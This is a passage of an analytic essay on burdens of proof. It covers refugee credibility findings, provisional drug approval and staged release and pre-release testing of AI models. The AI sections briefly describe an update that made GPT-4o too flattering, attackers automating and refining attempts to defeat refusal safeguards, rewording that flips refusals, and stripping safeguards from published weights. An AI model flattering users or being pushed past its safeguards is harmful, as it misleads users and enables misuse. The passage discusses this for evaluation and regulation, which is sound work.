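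### How much danger, and how sure of the facts

In Grahl-Madsen's example, the official knows that every tenth man is persecuted, and the only uncertainty is whether this particular man will be one of them. In a real hearing, the official may also doubt whether the applicant comes from that country or belongs to the persecuted group. The law therefore has to settle both how much danger is enough and how sure the official must be of the facts that the danger depends on.

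Canadian adjudicators accept as fact whatever they find probably true. They then apply a much lower threshold to the danger itself, asking whether the claimant faces more than a mere possibility of harm. In Britain, claimants had to show a well-founded fear to "a reasonable degree of likelihood", as Sweeney explained in *Credibility, Proof and Refugee Law*. Parliament then split the question in the Nationality and Borders Act 2022. Officials first decide on the balance of probabilities whether the claimant has a characteristic that could attract persecution, such as a religion or political opinion, and really does fear persecution because of it. Only then do they assess the danger of return, still using the lower "reasonable likelihood" standard. A claimant whom the official thinks 45% likely to be telling the truth about their religion may therefore be refused before the official considers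 that danger.

Suppose that the law protects anyone with at least a 10% risk, and that only members of a banned party are in danger.

| How sure the official is that the claimant is a member | Risk to members | Overall risk | Decision if the official settles the facts first | Decision on the overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 20% | Refuse | Protect |
| 60% | 12% | 7.2% | Protect | Refuse |
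| 90% | 50% | 45% | Protect | Protect |

The first claimant is in far more danger than the second, but settling the facts first protects only the second. The method wrongly rejects some claimants and wrongly accepts others, so the objection to it does not depend on sympathy for claimants.

Evans Cameron's book *Refugee Law's Fact-Finding Crisis* proposes the alternative in the last column and names it after *Karanakaran*, a British judgment from 2000. According to Melissa Anderson's review, the adjudicator would carry every doubt through to the final decision and have to consider other explanations for whatever looks suspicious. The approach would also require the adjudicator to resolve any remaining doubt in the claimant's favor, and that requirement needs a separate argument.

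### Evans Cameron's argument

Officials who decide refugee claims are often in doubt. Evans Cameron (2018), in *Setting the Scene*, points out that they have to predict a danger in another country with little information and no expert tools, and often with only the claimant's word. In a lecture, *Toward 'fair, transparent and protection-sensitive' credibility judgments*, Evans Cameron (2019) contrasted this with telling a stranger your birthday. The chance that any given date is right is about 1 in 365, but the stranger believes you because you have no reason to lie. A refugee claimant does have a reason to lie, and even a true story is often improbable, because the people who reach a hearing are those who had some luck along the way, such as meeting a helpful clerk at the passport office.

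Watching claimants doesn't help much in judging whether they are telling the truth. Hundreds of studies have found that people who judge strangers' honesty by signs such as fidgeting or hesitation do only slightly better than a coin toss, and experienced detectives do no better than students. Changes in a story don't prove that it is false, either. Evans Cameron described a study that surveyed about 1,400 Canadian students within hours of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and again eight months later. By then, more than one in ten clearly remembered where they had been, who they were with and what they were doing, but were wrong on every point. When researchers asked American veterans the same 19 yes-or-no questions about their war experiences two years apart, 88% changed at least one answer.

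Her next premise is that the law has to address this doubt. An official who is unsure still has to accept or reject the allegation, so the uncertainty will count against someone. A legislature or court cannot sensibly choose whom it counts against without a view on which mistake is worse.

Judges of Canada's Federal Court disagree about whether it is worse to refuse a genuine refugee or to accept an unfounded claim, and an adjudicator can cite whichever line of judgments supports the result. *The Wrong Mistake: Sending a Refugee Home* (2018), a book chapter, collects judgments in which judges worry about refusing genuine refugees. They overturn refusals by adjudicators who ignored psychiatric reports or expected too much of a traumatized person's memory. In one case, the adjudicator had said that a woman had no trouble testifying, although she had sobbed, been unable to breathe properly and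 left the hearing for the hospital. Another chapter of the same book, *The Wrong Mistake: Accepting an Unfounded Claim* (2018), describes judgments that treat claimants as ordinary litigants. Claimants must prove any vulnerability, and judges assume that they calculate risks and act in their own interest.

The last premise is that wrongly refusing a refugee is the worse mistake. Evans Cameron gives two familiar reasons, the severity of the harm and the weakness of the person who suffers it, and a third that is more specific to refugee law. Anyone who meets the definition in the 1951 Refugee Convention is a refugee, whether or not any government recognizes them as one. The Convention also forbids countries to send refugees back to persecution, a rule known as non-refoulement. An innocent person convicted of a crime is legally guilty until someone overturns the verdict, but a wrongly refused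 refugee is still a refugee, and sending them home breaks the treaty.

No country can promise never to make a mistake. Evans Cameron concludes that the treaty must therefore require countries to design their procedures so that they resolve doubt in the claimant's favor. She proposes a maxim for refugee law modeled on Blackstone's, but leaves out his ratio because arguments about it have been a distraction.

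This is a good argument for treating a wrongful refusal as worse than a wrongful grant. A country that treated the two mistakes as equal would be ignoring its promise to avoid one of them. But an official can't use the argument to work out how much doubt is too much. If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful grant, the threshold is 33%, and if it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%. Both thresholds are consistent with the maxim, and the difference between them would decide a great many cases.

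The third premise also has limited support. Anderson notes that Evans Cameron chose judgments from the two ends of the spectrum and left out those in the middle. The selected judgments show that an adjudicator can choose either answer, but they can't show how often adjudicators choose each one or how many outcomes would change if the courts settled on a single answer.

### The case for stricter proof

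The best argument for stricter proof is the one about incentives from the previous section, and it does not assume that most claimants are lying. Asylum is worth far more than the effort of applying, and a claimant's account of events abroad is hard to check. If officials must believe everyone they cannot show to be lying, more people with weak claims will apply, and some will risk a dangerous journey to do it.

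There is some evidence that applicants respond to policy. The economist Timothy Hatton studied asylum applications to developed countries in *The Rise and Fall of Asylum* (2009) and attributed about a third of their decline after 2001 to tougher policies. However, the decline does not show how many false applications were deterred, because tougher policies may also deter people with true stories, and a count of applications does not separate the two groups.

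Weak claims also take up hearing time, so genuine refugees wait longer for an answer, often without a secure right to work or to bring their children. Public confidence is harder to measure but may matter more. Voters who believe that anyone with a good story can get asylum are more likely to demand that their country tighten its asylum law or stop taking refugees from camps abroad. On this view, a refusal that is unfair to one claimant may help preserve the system for many others.

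The security argument concerns rare cases with very large losses. An official who wrongly admits someone planning an attack endangers people who had no say in the decision and whose interests are not represented at the refugee hearing. People who would give this risk more weight can cite the Convention's exceptions for serious criminals and people who endanger the host country.

Evans Cameron answers the security point in a footnote to her study of Canadian refusals. She left out cases that depended on identity or on exclusion for serious crimes, because those questions raise different considerations about which mistake to prefer. This separation is sensible, because an official can give a woman the benefit of the doubt about whether her husband beat her without also giving it about who she is. The security argument therefore supports strict checks on identity and criminal history, but gives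 little support for disbelieving people about what happened to them.

Evans Cameron has two replies to the argument about fraud. The first is that criminal courts have favored the accused for centuries and still convict many people. Likewise, adjudicators who gave claimants the benefit of the doubt would still refuse many of them, because they would often feel confident that the claimant was lying. This is probably true, but it's an awkward defense, because her own evidence is that such confidence has little to do with accuracy. If better training made adjudicators less confident, they would accept more claims, and the critics' concern about fraud would return.

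Evans Cameron's second reply is that an official's only job is to decide the claim. She imagines a judge who doubts that a defendant is guilty but convicts him anyway because the conviction will reduce crime. That would be plainly unfair, and refusing a believable refugee to discourage others would be equally unfair. This is a good objection to an official adjusting the standard case by case, but a weaker one to a legislature, which sets one standard for everyone and is supposed to consider the effects. Kaplow's argument that we should choose burdens of proof by their effects on behavior applies to a legislature, although the Refugee Convention limits how it may act on that argument.

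Some invented figures show what is at stake in this dispute. Suppose that of 1,000 claims, 600 are well founded.

| | Genuine refugees refused | Unfounded claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 120 | 80 |
| Generous rule, same applicants | 30 | 200 |
| Generous rule, 400 more unfounded claims | 30 | 400 |

If the applicants stay the same, the generous rule accepts 1.3 more unfounded claims for each refugee it saves from refusal. If the rule attracts 400 more unfounded claims, that figure rises to 3.6. Someone who thinks a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful grant should prefer the generous rule in both cases, while someone who thinks it is twice as bad should prefer it only if the applicants stay the same. The argument about fraud therefore depends partly on how many more unfounded claims a looser standard attracts, which researchers could estimate.

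### How 303 Canadian refusals explained disbelief

For *Risk and the Reasonable Refugee*, Evans Cameron (2023) asked Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board for the first 1,000 refusals of 2016 and analyzed those from the Montreal office. After she removed 13 cases decided on identity or exclusion, 303 decisions by 25 adjudicators remained. Lawyers or other counsel represented the claimants in 96% of them.

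In 259 of the 303 refusals (85%), adjudicators concluded that the claimant had tried to deceive them. In 217 cases, disbelief was the only reason for the refusal. The most widely quoted figure, 63%, is the share of the 259 deception findings that relied on how the claimant had responded to danger. Those findings account for 53% of all refusals.

| Behavior that the adjudicator found suspicious | Share of the 259 findings of deception |
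|---|---|
| Delay in claiming protection | 29% |
| Other risky behavior | 24% |
| Delay in leaving home | 17% |
| Failure to claim in another safe country | 15% |
| Returning home | 14% |

Some decisions appear in more than one row. In 43% of the 162 decisions that used this reasoning, the adjudicator compared the claimant with an unspecified "person" in danger. One adjudicator, writing about a female claimant, said that a person who fears for "his" life would seek protection at the first opportunity. In almost a quarter of the 162 decisions, the adjudicator required the claimant to have acted immediately.

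Research on how people respond to danger gives good reason to doubt this standard. In one study of people living with repeated terrorist attacks, over 60% felt their lives were in danger, but none had moved away, and nearly half said they coped by trying to ignore the situation. People also stay in the path of fires and storms to protect their homes.

To know how much a delay should count against a claimant, an adjudicator would need to know how often truthful claimants delay and how often liars do. The research covers truthful claimants much better than liars, who could invent a prompt escape, although their date of arrival may be on record. Suppose 40% of truthful claimants and 50% of liars delay. A delay is then weak evidence of lying, and would lower an adjudicator's estimate that a claimant is truthful from, for example, 52% to 46%. But if the adjudicator must accept any account that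 is probably true and reject the rest, that small change reverses the decision.

The study is limited because one person coded the decisions, which all came from one office. Evans Cameron looked at how adjudicators justified their conclusions, which may differ from how they reached them. The sample included no accepted claims, so we don't know how often adjudicators forgave the same delays in someone they believed. The study also doesn't show how many of the 303 people were telling the truth. In 2020 the Board issued new guidance that adjudicators should consider a claimant's age and psychological condition, but it kept much of the older advice about delay. Evans Cameron, Herlihy and Hynie report that officials in Canada, Australia and Britain give quite similar reasons for disbelieving claimants, so Montreal is probably not exceptional.

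### Officials who disagree

Evans Cameron told the Kaldor Centre (2019), a refugee law research institute in Sydney, that seeking refugee protection has become "a game of chance". The best-known measurements come from the United States. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag analyzed about 140,000 decisions by immigration judges and 133,000 by asylum officers. They compared officials who worked in the same office and decided many claims from the same country. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, and another in the same building granted it to 88%.

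Comparing judges can reveal errors even when no one knows which claims were true. Suppose two judges each decide 100 claims from similar groups of applicants, and the first grants 5 while the second grants 88. If 50 applicants in each group deserve asylum, the first judge wrongly refuses at least 45 people and the second wrongly accepts at least 38. If only 20 deserve it, those minimums are 15 and 68. At least 83 of the 200 decisions are wrong, however many applicants in each group deserve asylum. But the comparison cannot show which judge is closer to the truth, so it supports neither a stricter standard nor a looser one.

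The calculation assumes that the two judges receive similar claims. Courts usually assign cases more or less at random, but a judge who handles more applicants in detention or without lawyers will see weaker files. Miami's gap is probably too large for such differences to explain fully, though smaller gaps elsewhere may have innocent causes.

Canada has had similar disparities. Evans Cameron described an adjudicator who refused about 172 claims in a row over three years. If each of those claims had just a 2% chance of being well founded, the chance that he was right every time would be about 3%. For comparison, each of the Board's three offices accepted 66% of the claims it decided on the merits in 2016.

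Evans Cameron blames the divided case law for part of this problem. In *The Battle for the Wrong Mistake*, Evans Cameron (2019) argues that adjudicators may choose between the two lines of judgments according to which harm comes to mind more easily. She uses the reforms of Jason Kenney, a Conservative immigration minister, to show how governments can influence that choice. An adjudicator who keeps hearing about bogus refugees may come to fear accepting one, even if the evidence in the files has not changed.

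The American figures suggest that clearer law would be of limited help, since the two Miami judges worked under the same federal statute and the same appeals court. Evans Cameron concedes that no legal rule could have made David fair. A clear statement of which mistake is worse would still help conscientious adjudicators, and it would give an appeals court grounds to overturn decisions that ignore it. To reduce the disparities, an authority would probably also have to compare its officials' decisions regularly and ask the outliers to explain theirs.

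### What happens after the decision

Records of false approvals exist mainly for security cases. In *Extreme Vetting of Immigrants* (2018), David Bier of the Cato Institute estimated that American checks let in 13 people between 2002 and 2016 who already held extremist views and later committed a terrorism offense. That is about one for every 29 million approvals of visas and other immigration status. One of the 13 carried out a deadly attack in the United States.

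Cato favors more immigration, and its count depends on judging when each person became an extremist. The count also omits people the authorities never caught. Still, even if the true number were ten times higher, failures would be very rare. This does not prove that the checks work well, because terrorists may be so rare among applicants that almost any system would have a low failure rate. Comparing the two kinds of error would also require knowing how many harmless people the checks kept out, and no one knows that number.

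There is much less evidence about false denials. In *Deported to Danger* (2020), the campaign group Human Rights Watch identified 138 Salvadorans who were killed since 2013 after the United States had deported them. It also found more than 70 who had suffered sexual violence, torture or other serious harm, or had disappeared. The group noted that no government or international organization systematically monitored what happened to deported people in El Salvador.

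These deaths prove that some people were right to be afraid, but they aren't a count of wrongful refusals. Many deported people never apply for asylum. Some killings would not qualify as persecution under the Convention, which covers only harm for certain reasons, such as religion or political opinion. A person who goes into hiding and survives may also have had a good claim. To estimate an error rate, researchers would have to follow a random sample of refused claimants for several years. This would be difficult and could endanger them, since a visit from a foreign researcher might attract the attention of the authorities they fled.

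Schmidt complained about the unequal visibility of errors at the FDA, and the imbalance is even greater in asylum decisions. A refugee who dies after deportation may leave no record in the country that refused them, whereas a patient who dies for lack of a drug at least appears in the country's own health statistics.

### What carries over to products

The problem of unstated preferences applies most directly to safety approval. A drug reviewer interpreting an ambiguous liver test is in the same position as a refugee adjudicator. If the agency hasn't said which mistake is worse, reviewers will decide according to their own fears, as the FDA official who distrusted drug companies may have done.

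An approval agency could test for this problem more easily than a court can. It could give the same file to two reviewers who don't know each other's answer and record how often they disagree. When they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the agency would learn something about its accuracy long before it knew which products were safe. Agreement would be weaker evidence of accuracy, because two reviewers trained in the same office may make the same mistake.

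Products can also be good without the right paperwork, like the old, cheap medicine in the previous section that no company would pay to test. In both fields, authorities seldom find out how the cases they refused would have turned out.

The main difference is who controls the evidence. A drug company designs its own trials and can run another if the first leaves doubt, so putting the burden on the company produces information that would not otherwise exist. A refugee who fled without documents cannot go back and ask the police for a record of the torture, and a heavy burden of proof mostly leads to refusals. Evans Cameron proposes that officials should believe claimants unless convinced that they are lying. That would be a poor rule for a company's safety claims, because the company can produce more evidence. The visitor who can show the officer a payslip and a return ticket is closer to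 the company's position than the refugee is.

Refusal also harms refugees and companies differently. A refugee has a right under international law not to be sent back and personally suffers the worst consequences of a wrongful refusal, while a company has no comparable right to sell a product and loses money. Patients who needed the drug may die, but they are not the applicant, and the agency is not deciding their individual cases. Their losses should count in full in B, the cost of a false denial. Those losses justify a looser standard where the drug is likely to help, but they don't justify giving the company the benefit of the doubt about facts it could have tested.

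## Provisional approval, staged release and withdrawal

The cost rule assumed that an authority approves or refuses a product once and for all. An authority can also approve it for a limited time or a limited group, see what happens, and then widen the approval or withdraw it.

### When it pays to approve and learn

In a hypothetical example, a product could be on sale for five years. Each year of sales brings a benefit of 10 if the product is good and a harm of 30 if it is bad. The authority thinks it is probably good but will know for certain only after a year of evidence. Withdrawing the product from everyone causes a loss of 5, because users have to switch to something else.

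| Decision | Expected value if 60% likely to be good | If 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse permanently | 0 | 0 |
| Approve permanently | −30 | +10 |
| Approve for everyone, withdraw after a year if bad | +16 | +33 |
| Approve for a tenth of users, then widen or withdraw | +23.2 | +32.1 |
| Keep it off the market during a one-year trial | +24 | +32 |

The fourth row assumes that release to a tenth of the users reveals as much as full release and costs a tenth as much to withdraw.

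Permanent approval requires a 75% probability that the product is good. Provisional approval for everyone requires only 41%. Under provisional approval, a bad product does harm for one year, so L is 35 including the cost of withdrawal, while a good product brings five years of benefit, so B is 50. Starting with a tenth of users lowers the required probability to 8%.

In the last row, a trial could answer the question just as quickly without a release, so waiting is better for the 60% product. Selling a product in the meantime is worthwhile only if it is at least 78% likely to be good. Doubt alone therefore does not justify provisionally approving a weaker product. The authority also needs a reason to think that the evidence will come only from real use, or much sooner that way.

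Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study the case where only real use produces the evidence. They show that a regulator should then block an activity only if it does harm on average and would cost too much to undo. For the 60% product, the limit on the cost of withdrawal is 45. Learning is worth more when the possible outcomes differ more widely and when there is more time left to use what is learned.

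All of this depends on the evidence arriving and the authority acting on it. If the authority approves the 60% product for everyone and a bad product stays on sale for two years instead of one, the expected value falls from 16 to 4. After three years it is −8, so refusal would be better. Now suppose the study has an 80% chance of finishing on time, and the authority has an 80% chance of withdrawing a product that the study shows to be bad. If a bad product stays on sale for all five years when either step fails, the expected value is −0.6.

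If approval lapsed after a year unless the study succeeded, the value would rise to 10.6 on the same assumptions, even though some good products would also lose approval. Because approval would end by default, a bad product would no longer stay on sale just because the study was late or an official hesitated.

### Accelerated approval

The FDA has used provisional approval on a large scale since 1992. Under its accelerated approval program, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For cancer drugs, this is usually the share of patients whose tumors shrink. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to verify the benefit.

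Surrogates save time because a tumor can shrink in weeks, while a difference in survival may take years to appear. But the tumor can grow back, and a toxic drug can shrink tumors and still shorten lives. According to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025), the usual cancer surrogates have only a weak to moderate association with survival or quality of life.

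Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed all 166 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 61% to regular approval, 18% had been withdrawn, and 20% still had accelerated approval. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal took a median of 3.8 years.

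Conversion does not always mean that patients live longer or feel better. Only a third of the converted uses had shown a significant survival benefit in the confirmatory trial. The ASCO Post reports that a separate study led by Ian Liu found that 43% of cancer drugs had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life within five years. Yet AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) gives 22% withdrawn and 15% with trials still running, which leaves 63% converted. More drugs convert than show a benefit because the FDA often accepts a surrogate in the confirmatory trial as well. A drug without a proven survival benefit may still have one, since many trials are too small or too short to detect it, but the program was supposed to establish whether it does.

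Withdrawals used to be slow. For approvals granted between 1992 and 2001 that ended in withdrawal, the median time from approval to withdrawal was 10.4 years, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. For the following decade it was 9.7 years. AACR reports a fall to 3.6 years for more recent drugs. Part of that fall may reflect shorter follow-up, because a study published in 2024 could not record a ten-year delay for a drug approved in 2016.

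Slow conversion to full approval is a warning sign. Tibau and colleagues found that conversion took a median of 2.3 years when the confirmatory trial showed a large benefit and 3.9 years when it did not. A company with a weak drug has less incentive to finish the trial than a company with a strong one, because it can keep selling the drug until there is a result. Release can also slow the trial, since patients who can already buy a drug have less reason to join a study that might give them something else. Conversion took 2.8 years when the trial was already running at approval and 5.6 years when it was not.

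Accelerated approval still did a lot of good. Naci and colleagues estimated that about 179,000 Medicare patients who took these cancer drugs between 2012 and 2020 gained about 76,000 years of life compared with waiting for the confirmatory trials, at an added cost to Medicare of $263,000 per year gained. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain. However, 17% of the patients took drugs for uses that were later withdrawn, and fewer than half took a drug with a proven survival benefit. Provisional approval should do best when, as here, a few drugs are very large successes and many others have little value. But the overall gain is little help to a patient who took one of the others without knowing how weak the evidence was.

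### Makena and Aduhelm

The FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection, in 2011 because a trial had found that it reduced births before 37 weeks. In 2019, the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found that the drug neither reduced premature births nor improved newborns' health. The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawal in 2020. The manufacturer contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023, 12 years after its approval and about four years after the confirmatory trial had failed.

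The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in June 2021 because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The agency's outside advisers, however, had overwhelmingly rejected the evidence that it slowed the disease. The FDA gave the manufacturer, Biogen, until 2030 to finish the confirmatory trial. Biogen dropped Aduhelm in 2024 and ended the trial early, so we still don't know whether the drug worked.

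Few patients took Aduhelm, mainly because Medicare decided in 2022 to pay for it only in clinical trials. In effect, Medicare imposed a limited release that the FDA had not required. *A review of public comments submitted to the Centers for Medicare* found that most comments on Medicare's proposal said there was too little evidence of benefit.

### Promised studies and the 2022 reform

The FDA also orders follow-up studies for drugs with regular approval. Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, examined the 20 drugs approved in 2008. The FDA required 85 follow-up studies for 19 of them. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of these commitments and submitted another eight for review, according to Healio's *Expedited FDA reviews examined in new study* (2013).

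*Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports on a newer study, which found that companies had completed 76 of 88 follow-up trials (86%) for drugs approved from 2016 to 2023. That study probably counted a much narrower set of commitments, since only 59 of its 370 drugs had any such trial, compared with 19 of 20 in 2008. The two figures therefore do not show that compliance rose from 31% to 86%.

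In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be "underway prior to approval, or within a specified time period" afterwards. Congress also streamlined withdrawal, and an FDA spokesperson said the agency could now act more quickly (Medical Xpress, 2024). The FDA first used the new procedure against Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug whose confirmatory trial had suggested it might shorten lives. Withdrawal took about seven months from proposal to decision, compared with two and a half years for Makena. However, the company had already stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States, so the case is weak evidence of how the procedure would work against a company still earning revenue from its drug.

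Some confirmatory trials still miss their deadlines. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found 67 cancer drugs with unverified accelerated approvals in the United States, 18 of them past the deadline for their confirmatory trial. Some of these approvals predate the reform, and judging the later ones will take several more years.

The law did not make accelerated approvals lapse automatically, whereas the European Union's version, conditional approval, lapses after one year unless the regulator renews it. But *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* found that the last required study for a cancer medicine was due a median of about four years after approval. Regulators therefore have to renew an approval several times before the main evidence exists, and a yearly lapse with routine renewal puts little pressure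 on companies.

### Control before and after release

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models how an authority should combine testing before release with learning afterwards. Evidence accumulates gradually in both periods, and the ideal policy has three cut-offs for the probability that the product is good. To use invented numbers, the authority might abandon the product during testing if the probability falls to 20%, release it if the probability reaches 80%, and withdraw it if the probability later falls to 40%.

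The cut-off for withdrawal is lower than for release because withdrawal is final in the model, and a product on sale keeps producing evidence that might support it. So an authority can be right to leave a product on sale even when the evidence for it would not have justified approval. This conclusion is weaker if the authority can suspend a product, test it further and bring it back.

A company with no regulation would release immediately and never withdraw, because in the model it earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad. Henry and colleagues compare three remedies:

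- **Liability** makes the company pay for harm. It works perfectly if the company earns the full social value of a good product. If society gains much more than the company does, full liability makes the company give up on research and withdraw products too soon.
- **Withdrawal powers** let the authority remove a bad product but leave the release decision to the company.
- **Authorization** gives the authority control of both release and withdrawal, although the company still decides how much research to pay for.

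They conclude that authorization is best for products with large benefits to others, and that the authority should set both cut-offs for these products below the ideal level to encourage research. Regulation should rely more on liability when the benefits to others are small.

Their explanation fits the strict testing of drugs reasonably well, but they also present aircraft certification as an example of sensibly lenient approval backed by liability. The Boeing 737 MAX was certified 394 days after its first flight. Two of the planes later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash. In the main model, harm builds up steadily and stops on withdrawal. Withdrawal comes too late to prevent harm that happens in a single event.

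Companies also adapt to the prospect of withdrawal. Ottaviani and Wickelgren note that a company may avoid a useful project if it expects to bear the cost of reversing it, or may behave better to keep its approval. It may also deliberately make reversal harder. American and European regulators cleared Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, and the U.S. Federal Trade Commission sued to challenge it six years later. By then Facebook had begun to integrate the two services, which made a breakup more expensive.

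A regulator's strong powers after release can also discourage companies from looking for harm beforehand. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that has fewer resources for making its product work if it also searches for harm. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, finding harm only exposes the company to a fine. If the regulator bans such products but fines known harm as heavily as possible, a company that documents the harm avoids the ban but loses all its profit to the fine, so it still has no reason to search. The regulator can restore the incentive by banning some products without proof of harm or by limiting fines, but then some of its decisions after release will be worse. The model covers products that companies cannot easily modify once they find harm, so it may be too pessimistic about software.

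### What a developer can undo

A developer can offer an AI model as a hosted service, which runs on computers the developer controls, or publish its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. How hard the model is to withdraw depends heavily on which option the developer chooses.

The developer of a hosted model can block a user, disable a feature or switch the model off within hours. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days because the update had made it too flattering. But switching a model off does not recall the code it wrote or the instructions it gave, and other developers may have trained their own models on its answers. Users also come to depend on a model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that it restored the model for paying users within days. A regulator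 that ordered a popular model off the market would face the same complaints, and others from businesses that had built products on it.

Nobody can recall published weights, so the authority has to treat a decision to allow publication as permanent. Anyone with a copy can run the model privately, remove its safeguards and pass it on. In the five-year example, publication would raise the required probability from 41% back to 75%, because a bad product could do harm for all five years. Publication also has benefits that belong in B, such as independent research and protection against a developer that cuts off its users. If equally capable weights are already public, publishing another set adds less harm.

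A developer can sensibly host a model first and publish the weights later if nothing goes wrong. But a good record as a hosted service can be misleading, because the developer could filter requests and ban abusive accounts, and nobody outside could retrain the model. To learn how the published version might behave, testers would have to remove those protections and try to modify the model themselves.

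### What each stage can reveal

Staged access means that a developer opens a model in stages, to larger groups or with fewer restrictions, and makes each stage depend on evidence from the one before. A slow launch that adds users every week as more computers become available doesn't qualify, because its expansion doesn't depend on evidence. The plan has to state in advance who gets access to what, which evidence the developer will collect, which results would widen or end access, and what happens if the evidence is late.

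| Stage | Evidence it can yield | Harm it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside the company | Errors and unwanted actions during long, real tasks | Misuse by outsiders |
| Selected outside testers | Ways to defeat the safeguards | Attacks that need more time or expertise than the testers have |
| Limited group of customers | How often common failures occur in ordinary work | Rare failures and people whom the developer screened out |
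| Open access to a hosted model | Rare failures and actual misuse | Harm that appears slowly or away from the service |
| Published weights | What outsiders can make the model do | Most private misuse, because the developer has no logs |

A small trial release is unlikely to reveal rare misuse. If one user in 100,000 would attempt a serious attack, a trial group of 10,000 ordinary users has a 90% chance of containing no such person. Screening makes the group even less representative, because the developer picks people it trusts. A group of a million users would almost certainly include an attacker, but the developer would then learn of the danger from the attack itself. Staged access therefore works well for frequent, modest harms, such as bad medical advice, but poorly for a harm that must not happen even once.

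### Harm before any release

Control over release comes too late for some harms. A model that can use software tools might damage other people's computer systems during training or testing. Employees might misuse an unreleased model, or add insecure code it wrote to the company's own systems. Thieves who copy the weights bypass every later stage of release. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them online within about a week.

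Drug law addresses the equivalent problem by requiring permission earlier. Carpenter and Ezell note that every drug under study in the United States must have investigational new drug status, so a company needs the FDA's permission long before it can sell anything. A similar regime for AI could require permission before a large training run or before employees start using a new model. It would prevent some harms that approval at release can't, but each additional approval requirement can also delay a safe model. Before training begins, there is no model to test, so the authority would have to judge the developer's security and its plans for containing the model.

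## What evidence before release can prove about an AI model

A developer can test a model thousands of times before anyone outside the company uses it. Suppose testers send it 300 harmful requests and it refuses every one. They can then estimate an upper limit on how often it fails to refuse, though they can't conclude that it always refuses.

### What a clean record proves

Let p be the chance that the model fails on a single trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% convention, a failure rate is still plausible if it would produce no failures in n trials at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

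| Trials | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1.6 in a million |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. But if users sent 100,000 harmful requests a year, a model that had passed 300 trials could still answer about 1,000 of them.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use. Tests of AI models usually meet neither condition. If the 300 trials are 30 different requests sent ten times each, and the model nearly always treats the same request the same way, the testers effectively have about 30 trials, and the bound is 10% instead of 1%.

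Users phrase things in ways testers don't think of. They write in other languages, paste in long documents and continue conversations for hours. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) cite research in which small changes to the form of harmful requests made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. A test that uses one wording per request would miss these switches.

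Some users also try to make the model fail. After 30,000 clean trials, testers can put an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate. At that rate, an attacker who automates 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal and share what works. The average failure rate on ordinary requests is therefore a poor measure of what a determined person can get the model to do.

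### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl propose using such bounds to license AI systems. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs over which the system must meet it. The developer or an outside body then tests the system by sampling, without needing to see inside it.

To test an image classifier, testers take a picture that the system labels correctly and make many slightly altered copies. For each copy, they record the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, testers can calculate how often the system would choose the wrong answer, even if it never did so during the test. They repeat this for many pictures, average the results and add a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound. The system passes if this bound is within the authority's limit.

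The proposal's best feature is that the authority has to choose the limit publicly and in advance. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. It's a practical way to apply the ceiling on disasters described earlier.

But the certificate covers much less than a regulator of frontier models would want to know. It excludes deliberate attacks and any input outside the chosen range. It also assumes a normal distribution, and that assumption often fails when testers add random typing errors to a language model's input. In one comparison, the method's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, which were around 94%. That is accurate enough for a system that fails one time in twenty, but an error of that size is more than a million times larger than a failure limit of one in a billion.

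Levy and Perl apply that limit, taken from aviation, to the example of a car's emergency braking system. They present no test results for a real car, and the number of samples needed would be a serious obstacle. They calculate their margin for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which is very cautious because it makes few assumptions. Shrinking that margin to one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about two quintillion pictures. Counting failures instead would take about 4.6 billion trials without a failure. Statistical certification looks useful for frequent, accidental errors in a narrow task, but it can't show that a general-purpose model is safe from rare misuse.

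### Drawing out what a model can do

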